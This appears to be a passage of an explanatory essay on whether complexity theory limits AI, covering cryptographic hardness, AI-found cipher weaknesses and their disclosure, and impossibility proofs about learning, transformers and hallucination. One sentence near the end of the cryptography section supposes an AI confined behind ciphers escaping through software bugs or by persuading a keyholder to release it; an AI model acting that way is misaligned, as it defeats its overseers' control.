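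A proof that P differs from NP might not rule out anything we would want a machine to do. P could differ from NP even if some algorithm solved SAT in n^(log log n) steps, which is more than polynomial. With logarithms to base 2, a formula of 1,000 variables would take about 9 billion steps, or nine seconds at a billion steps a second.

### Conjectured limits

Anyone who bases an argument about AI on an unproved limit risks seeing that limit refuted, as ETH was. Other conjectured limits were proved that same autumn, including the Unique Games conjecture and one about quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits, an ordinary computer can usually find the answer by looking at only polynomially more bits than a quantum computer would. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis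 Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved it with an internal Claude model. He adds that few experts expected quantum speedups of this kind anyway, and that the theorem does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers.

Even a proved limit constrains a real machine only if it applies at sizes the machine will meet. A few results in complexity theory give explicit sizes. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied WS1S, a logical language whose statements are about whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that a circuit able to determine whether any statement of up to 610 characters is true needs at least 10¹²⁵ logic gates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Their proof relies on no conjecture, so the limit also holds for circuits designed by a superhuman machine. But it is a worst-case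 limit, and a program called MONA routinely decides the WS1S statements that engineers write when they check hardware and software, including many much longer than 610 characters.

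## Is cryptography a wall that a superhuman machine cannot pass?

Engineers rarely encounter statements that are too hard for MONA, because they have no reason to write them. Cryptographers choose hard inputs on purpose, so ciphers are the clearest practical test of whether computational hardness can stop a capable machine.

A cipher has to meet stricter conditions than a hardness theorem establishes. Nearly every key must be hard to find, since a bank whose cipher fails for one key in a hundred exposes one customer in a hundred. The cipher must also be hard to break at a fixed key length. AES, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and an asymptotic bound does not guarantee security at those lengths. Finally, the cipher must withstand attacks its designers did not anticipate.

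### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

If someone found a practical algorithm showing that P equals NP, almost all modern encryption would fail, because an attacker can quickly check whether a guessed key turns an intercepted message into sensible text. But a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't prove any cipher safe, because it would show only that every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, and those inputs might be so rare that nobody would encounter them.

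A cipher also needs hard inputs that come with their answers, since the recipient has to be able to decrypt. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a cipher on a version of the packing problem, which is NP-hard. To let the recipient decrypt, they had to hide an easy packing problem inside each key, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time algorithm that uncovers it.

Modern cryptography therefore depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. A function f is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every randomized polynomial-time algorithm A and every power c,

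P( f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ) < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough, where x is a random string of n bits. In other words, an attacker who sees the output f(x) almost never finds an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in microseconds, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

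Whether one-way functions exist is an open problem, as the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Cryptography* notes. A proof that they do would also show that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, a machine could quickly reverse any function that is easy to compute. But the proof would be asymptotic, so it would not show how long a key must be. The refutation of ETH was also asymptotic, so it did not weaken ciphers.

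### The one-time pad

One cipher, the one-time pad, needs no unproved assumption. The sender and the recipient share a random key as long as the message. The sender compares the message and the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. With the message 1011 and the key 0110, the result is 1101. The recipient compares this result with the key in the same way and gets 1011 back.

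An attacker who sees the encrypted text 1101 and tries all 16 possible keys gets all 16 possible messages, once each. If the attacker thought beforehand that the message was 30% likely to be 1011, it is still 30% likely afterwards. In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that this holds for messages of any length. The encrypted text contains no information about the message except its length, so by the data-processing inequality no computation can extract any. This limit applies to any machine, including quantum computers and machines with infinite computing power.

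Shannon also proved that no cipher can be this secure with fewer keys than possible messages. Each key turns a given encrypted text into one message, so with too few keys, some messages could not have produced that text, and an attacker could rule them out. A two-gigabyte film therefore needs two gigabytes of key, which someone has to deliver in secret beforehand. The sender can use each key only once. In the 1940s American codebreakers read some Soviet messages because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pages of its pads.

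Shannon's guarantee no longer holds once keys are much shorter than messages. English text stored at eight bits per letter carries only about 1.5 bits of information per letter, so after about 20 letters, usually only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible AES keys gives readable text. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find that key, and beyond this length only the amount of work needed to find it protects the message.

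### Symmetric ciphers and quantum search

AES is a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same short key. It scrambles each block of text in 10 to 14 rounds, depending on key length. No theorem shows that finding a 128-bit key takes anything like 2¹²⁸ steps, which would be far beyond any real hardware. The evidence that it is so hard is that cryptographers have looked for a shortcut for a quarter of a century with little success. The best attack on the full cipher published by 2011 was only about four times faster than trying every key.

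A quantum computer could speed up the search with an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. The algorithm starts by giving each of the N keys an amplitude of 1/√N. The probability of observing a key is the square of its amplitude. Each early round adds about 2/√N to the amplitude of the right key. After about (π/4)√N rounds, that amplitude is close to 1 and the computer can read out the key.

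Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds, one after another, to find a 128-bit key. At a billion rounds a second, far faster than any planned machine, the search would take about 460 years. A million such machines would finish only a thousand times sooner, because splitting up a quantum search loses much of its advantage. A 256-bit key would take one machine about 8 × 10²¹ years. Grover's algorithm halves the effective key length, so doubling the key length restores the original security.

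Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in the 1990s that a quantum algorithm that can only test keys can't find the right one among N possibilities in much fewer than √N tests. This holds however intelligent the machine is. But like the no-free-lunch theorem for search, the bound treats the cipher as a black box, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut that uses the cipher's structure.

### Public-key schemes

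Two strangers must agree on a secret key before they can use a symmetric cipher. Public-key schemes solve this problem by giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that person, and a private key, which decrypts them.

RSA, published in 1978, encrypts messages using remainders. Take the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. Subtract one from each and multiply the results to get 2 × 10 = 20. The public key is 33 together with an exponent, say 3. The private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the private exponent, so real keys use a product with about 617 digits.

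The public key contains everything needed to determine the private one, so the scheme is secure only while nobody has a fast enough way to do it. Factoring probably isn't NP-hard, and it could turn out to be easy even if P differs from NP. New ideas have already helped attackers greatly. Trying every possible divisor of a 617-digit number would take around 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while the standard estimate for the best published methods is about 2¹¹².

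If a further idea made factoring a million times faster, a million H100s would take two months instead of 160,000 years, on the generous assumption that each step needs only one operation. A speedup of that size could leave the asymptotic running time unchanged.

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time, which breaks schemes based on factoring. It also breaks elliptic-curve schemes, the other main kind in use. Google has warned that cryptography must be ready for quantum computers by 2029, according to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*. The replacements, called post-quantum schemes, rely on other problems. ML-KEM, a standard from the US agency NIST, uses problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

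| Type of cipher | Reason to trust it | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Shannon's theorem | None |
| Symmetric, such as AES | Decades without a useful shortcut | Halves the effective key length |
| Post-quantum public-key, such as ML-KEM | No practical attack published | No practical attack published |
| RSA and elliptic curves | No practical attack published for ordinary computers | Breaks them |

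New post-quantum schemes can fail abruptly. Researchers broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competition, in an hour on a laptop. Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that all public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions that AI might overturn. Theory allows for this. Cryptographers can build symmetric ciphers and digital signatures from any one-way function, but nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from one-way functions alone. Nobody has ruled out the possibility that one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't, a scenario Russell Impagliazzo named "Minicrypt".

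### What AI has broken so far

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* provided public evidence that AI can find mathematical weaknesses in ciphers. It describes two main attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview found, each at a cost of about $100,000. Neither attack affects any system in use.

Claude found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. A signature scheme lets people prove that a message came from them. The work took 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in the field. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. It still takes exponential time, so larger keys remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security,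 though it would remove much of HAWK's appeal. A practical polynomial-time attack would be much harder to counter this way.

The other attack concerns a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten, which researchers study to judge the full cipher's security margin. Claude made the best earlier attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the encryptions of about 4 × 10³¹ texts of their own choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years to collect at a billion a second. The cipher's reputation for hardness evidently deterred Claude at first. In its first runs it wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and it made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas.

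Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that nobody can run the AES attack to test it, whereas anyone can run the HAWK attack on the weaker version and see within hours whether it recovers the key. A Lean proof can help, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right theorem.

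Green thought the timing was good because the world is already replacing its public-key schemes and can test the new ones before relying on them. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green makes an exception in case AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt.

On 30 November Anthropic published further results, this time about lattices. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) points out that they concern the new quantum-resistant schemes, not the ones most people rely on today. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) adds that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten deployed systems. It applies only to certain lattices with extra structure and doesn't improve any known attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream schemes.

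### The undisclosed findings

On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were holding back at least one cryptographic "bombshell", but much less sure what it was. Three days later, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) gave a reason to suspect that the companies had no such breakthrough. According to Zhang, 21 cryptographers formed a group that month to assess new attacks and advise on disclosure. No laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break of RSA at its usual key size.

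On 2 December, the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, and two other agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince described what was at risk: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography."

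On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice results and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

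The statement names no algorithm and gives no estimate of how much easier an attack becomes. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Prince's advice and the recommended remedy both suggest that the problem is in today's public-key schemes, where theory predicts trouble first, but neither company has confirmed this.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. If VandeHei is right, the findings mean that attacks need much less computing power than before, but still a lot. That would be serious for fixed key sizes, even if it changed nothing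 in complexity theory.

The government asked the companies to pause this work, according to VandeHei, who couldn't establish whether all of them had. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause. The same report says new rules might require security clearances for such research and let the NSA see the findings first.

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the theory of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people trust ciphers because others have tried for decades to break them, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The argument about containment seems strong, since two companies found weaknesses independently.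 A pause could still give people time to replace vulnerable systems, though it wouldn't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded and can decrypt later.

### Ciphers from undecidable problems

Because any conjecture about hardness might prove false, Zhang proposed in November 2026 that cryptographers look to undecidable problems instead. He concedes that undecidability alone doesn't make a cipher secure. A usable scheme needs a quick way to generate problems, such as polynomial equations, together with their secret solutions. Those problems must be hard on average, and the difficulty of finding the whole secret must also make each bit of the message hard to learn.

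Zhang's own example shows how far this is from undecidability. Two people share a random secret s of n bits. The sender publishes the values of some quadratic equations at s, picks a random string r, and adds up the bits of s in the positions where r has a 1. The sender then uses whether that total is odd or even to mask one bit of the message. A theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin guarantees that the mask is unpredictable if the equations form a one-way function. But Zhang acknowledges that this finite version is decidable and that its one-wayness is a separate assumption. The example also uses n secret bits to send one bit, whereas a one-time pad could use the same secret to send n bits without assuming one-wayness.

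The gap looks impossible to close for any cipher with short keys. The recipient must be able to use the key quickly, so an attacker can usually recognise the right key quickly too. Finding it is then a search that would be easy if P equalled NP, and undecidability offers no protection.

Kolmogorov complexity offers a more promising link. Zhang cites a 2020 result by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that one-way functions exist exactly when a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute on average, in a precise sense. The time limit guarantees that an algorithm for computing this version exists, so the result concerns only how much work the computation takes.

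### Getting in without breaking the cipher

Attackers often don't need to solve the hard problem. Before the July results, Claude had found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, which Anthropic attributes to programmers' mistakes in using the algorithms, not to the mathematics. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug of this kind, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys, because the code didn't check the length of a request.

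Hardness on random keys also helps only if the keys really are random. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues scanned the internet and were able to work out the RSA private keys of about one in 200 machines that offered encrypted connections. The keys were exposed mainly because devices had generated them from poor random numbers, not because RSA itself had become easier to break.

Even a one-time pad cannot protect a message from someone who reads it on the recipient's screen, steals the key or bribes the courier. An AI confined behind ciphers, as Adams suggests, might look for a bug in the surrounding software or persuade someone who holds a key to let it out.

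## Do impossibility proofs about learning and language models hold for the systems in use?

Several proofs about present-day AI work by constructing data or questions on which a learning program fails. People cite these proofs as evidence that machines can't learn to behave like humans, or that language models will always make things up. Both conclusions depend on whether the systems in use ever receive such inputs.

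### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim. It argues that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is intractable, and that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

They imagine an engineer who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect records of how people behave, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. From a distribution D she draws pairs (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some length K, that satisfies

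P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in situation s, so a random choice succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If two out of ten behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and a program that succeeds 21% of the time might be good enough. The engineer also doesn't have to succeed every time.

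The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning. The proof that it is intractable uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives samples (x, y), where y is a single bit. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no efficient algorithm can always do this, on standard assumptions about NP-hard problems.
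2. Suppose an efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists. Give it these samples, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance". This efficient procedure is nearly always right, which contradicts step 1. So no efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists.

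Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on a hash function's output. The proof therefore shows only that every efficient learning method fails on some source of data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is such a source.

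Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "whether an image is brighter than average grey". Every step still holds, because the proof uses no facts about people. The proof would then imply that learning to judge brightness is intractable, yet a program can learn to do it from a few examples. A similar substitution would imply that learning to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection is intractable, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012.

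Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the engineer's job is easier under their ideal conditions than in reality, so the real job must be at least as hard. But they also made the idealized job harder by requiring a method that works for every source of data.

A defender of the proof could reply that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour includes some scrambled outputs too. Guerzhoy agrees that no one can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret one-time pad, but he doesn't consider this an interesting failure. If the records include the person's intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to allow for learners whose inductive bias happens to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

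The theorem's low standard makes it easier to check whether the theorem applies to people. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even this standard. But writing is a human behaviour, and the situation the writer responds to is the preceding words. If 100 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 could plausibly come next, random choice picks one of them 0.2% of the time, while a language model does so almost every time. The difficulty might begin only with longer and more complicated situations, but the theorem is asymptotic and doesn't specify how large a situation must be before the difficulty begins.

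The argument also gives little reason to think the limit applies to machines more than to people. Children learn to behave like the people around them from far fewer examples than a language model uses. They can presumably do this because evolution gave them suitable inductive biases, and the theorem doesn't rule out engineers finding suitable ones too. Guerzhoy (2026) adds in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, our existence would mean either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

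In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem and say the sun will die out before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence. They don't address Guerzhoy's objection, which appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the original proof.

### What can a transformer compute in one pass?

Other arguments concern what a network could compute even with perfect training. Guerzhoy gives the example of n-gram models, older language models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model can't add arbitrarily long numbers, because long enough numbers don't fit in the text it can use. Some critics treat modern language models as larger n-gram models.

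Modern language models use a different design, the transformer, which can draw on its whole input but is limited by its fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer updates the model's numbers for every token at the same time, using information from the other tokens. One pass through all the layers produces one new token. A longer input requires more work within each layer but no extra layers, so the number of successive steps in a pass stays the same.

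William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this restriction exact in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that if a transformer's internal numbers have around log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, a fixed-depth circuit with polynomially many threshold gates can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve. The precision assumption is realistic, since log₂ n is about 20 bits for a million tokens and AI chips mostly use numbers of 8 to 32 bits.

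A game shows what this rules out. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and each move swaps the cups in two positions.

| Positions swapped | Position of the ball afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |

With only two cups, the ball's final position depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a threshold circuit of fixed depth can work out by counting. Such circuits can also handle three or four cups. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five cups, following the ball is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows the depth of the circuit to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. When Merrill and Sabharwal published their theorem, most specialists believed that NC¹ was larger than TC⁰, but nobody had proved it. If NC¹ is larger, no transformer can follow the ball through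 every series of swaps, however long, in a single pass.

This limit may not matter until the series is very long. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the cups, so a network can combine the swaps in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds. If each round needed four layers, a 96-layer model could do 24 rounds, enough for about 17 million swaps. Training may never produce this method, and a real model may fail on a much shorter series, but the theorem wouldn't be the reason.

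### Writing down the steps

A model can avoid the one-pass limit by writing out the second column of the table. Each position it writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, so each pass only has to look up the latest position and apply one more swap, however long the series is.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that a transformer can follow the cups if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input. If the number can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, so the ordinary limit on efficient computation replaces the limit on one pass. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the cup problem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Small transformers did badly when they had to give the final arrangement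 at once, but got nearly every answer right when they wrote out the arrangements in between.

These theorems concern what a transformer can do with ideal parameters, not how reliably a trained one does it. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 swaps without a mistake. The model also needs at least 1,000 sequential passes.

A model can avoid both problems by writing a short program with a loop and having an ordinary computer run it. The program is the same length for ten swaps or ten million, and the computer makes practically no mistakes. Leading models already write long chains of reasoning and run their own code, so the one-pass bound mainly affects models that have to answer immediately.

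### Must every model be wrong about something?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can avoid this completely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the proof, which uses diagonalisation, as Turing's did. The proof numbers all the models in some class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers, so every model is wrong about at least one question.

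The proof depends on letting the truth be any function a computer could calculate, which allows the "correct" answers to be defined as ones that contradict the models. It doesn't show that any model must be wrong about the capital of France or the dose of a drug. It also counts every answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would hallucinate constantly without ever stating a falsehood.

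Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof contradicts each model only once. It uses question k to contradict model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k. Going through the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on would repair the proof.

Another of their theorems uses a real question, whether a given program halts. Suppose a model answered "halts" or "runs forever" for every program and was wrong about only finitely many. Adding a table of corrections would produce a perfect halting checker, which is impossible. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. But, like Turing's proof, this applies only to a model that always answers.

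Infinitely many errors can be very rare. There are infinitely many perfect squares, but they make up only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) cites work by Suzuki and colleagues showing that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible, despite the diagonal argument.

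### Facts that appear only once

A statistical argument is more relevant to the mistakes people see. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and two colleagues at OpenAI explain how training produces false answers even when the training text contains no errors.

They relate writing true statements to recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training source with an equal number of random false ones, and uses the model to sort them. The test accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible false statements. Then

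error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ,

where V is the set of true statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training data. For a person's birthday, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only about 0.3%. A model that can't recognise the right date will therefore often write a wrong one.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen each one to know it. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. By an estimate that Turing devised, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the text never mentioned. If the model always gives a date, it will get nearly all of those wrong. Its minimum error rate for that kind of fact is therefore about 20%, which is much more informative than a proof that some error exists.

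This minimum applies to a model that has had only its initial training, whose probabilities match its data, and that answers even when it is unsure. It doesn't apply to a model that looks up the birthday or has learned to decline. Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program with a table of known answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

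They blame its persistence partly on how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On average, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points, so guessing always scores better than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the average score only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. If it loses three points, the chance has to be more than 75%.

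### Combining what a model knows

Karpowicz gives a different reason for overconfidence. He treats the parts of a language model as bidders in an auction for influence over the answer. He proves that when all the relevant parts compete over a fact they share, no way of combining them can be truthful, add no unsupported confidence, keep every part involved and give the best available answer all at once.

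Suppose two parts of a model give a statement probabilities of 80% and 60%. Transformers combine such contributions by adding numbers called logits, which here means multiplying the odds. Odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 become 6 to 1, or about 86%, which is higher than either part's probability. If both parts rely on the same evidence, the model has counted it twice. But if their evidence is independent, and the statement was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, 86% is correct.

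Karpowicz acknowledges that the amount of excess confidence depends on how the model is divided into parts. Despite the paper's title, he says that his theorems don't prove that every model or every query must fail, or that an overconfident answer must be false. In his own example, a model is asked about the result of trade talks but has information only that the talks took place. It can avoid failing by reporting that and adding that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz complains that people may find such an answer irritating.

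### Guessing and declining

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

Suppose, for example, that two models each know the answers to 60% of questions. On the rest, one model answers wrongly 60% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and otherwise they decline to answer. The first model gives wrong answers to 24% of all questions and the second to 2%. The diagonal argument applies equally to both models, so it can't be used to predict which of these error rates to expect.

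A low rate of confident false answers isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. But if developers can train a model to decline the questions it can't answer correctly, they could greatly reduce confident false answers without first building a model that can answer everything.

### The July 2026 reports

In July 2026 several news sites reported that some tasks are beyond any AI, however much data it has. The reports were based on *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), which *Nature Communications* published in 2026. The paper deals mainly with physical systems rather than language models. It examines when a program can learn a system's behavior from measurements, for example by finding the frequencies at which the system oscillates.

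Colbrook and colleagues construct systems that defeat any learning algorithm, including ones that make random choices. For some tasks, no algorithm can guarantee a success rate above 50%, even with unlimited data. A simpler puzzle shows how unlimited data can fail to help. A program reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and after each digit it must answer whether the whole sequence contains finitely or infinitely many 1s. It can change its answer any number of times but must eventually settle on the right one.

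An opponent can defeat any such program by sending 0s until it answers "finitely many", then sending a single 1, and repeating this forever. If the program keeps returning to "finitely many", the sequence contains infinitely many 1s and the program never settles on the right answer. If the program ever stops returning to that answer, the opponent sends only 0s from then on, so the sequence contains finitely many 1s and the program is again wrong.

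The theorem resembles the diagonal argument about hallucination, because in both cases the opponent designs the problem around the program. It doesn't show that a typical ocean current or chatbot behaves like this. The paper says only that its results "may" shed light on hallucination, since language models also build long outputs one step at a time and small changes can grow. The University of Cambridge repeated the suggestion in its announcement. SecurityLab's news report *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* (2026) ("Does AI really have no limits?") correctly noted that the work doesn't prove this mechanism causes chatbots' errors.

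The same paper also proves that learning succeeds under conditions that many physical systems meet, and it provides algorithms with guaranteed limits on their error. In tests on more than 40 years of Arctic sea ice records, these algorithms ran on a standard laptop and produced better forecasts than leading AI models.
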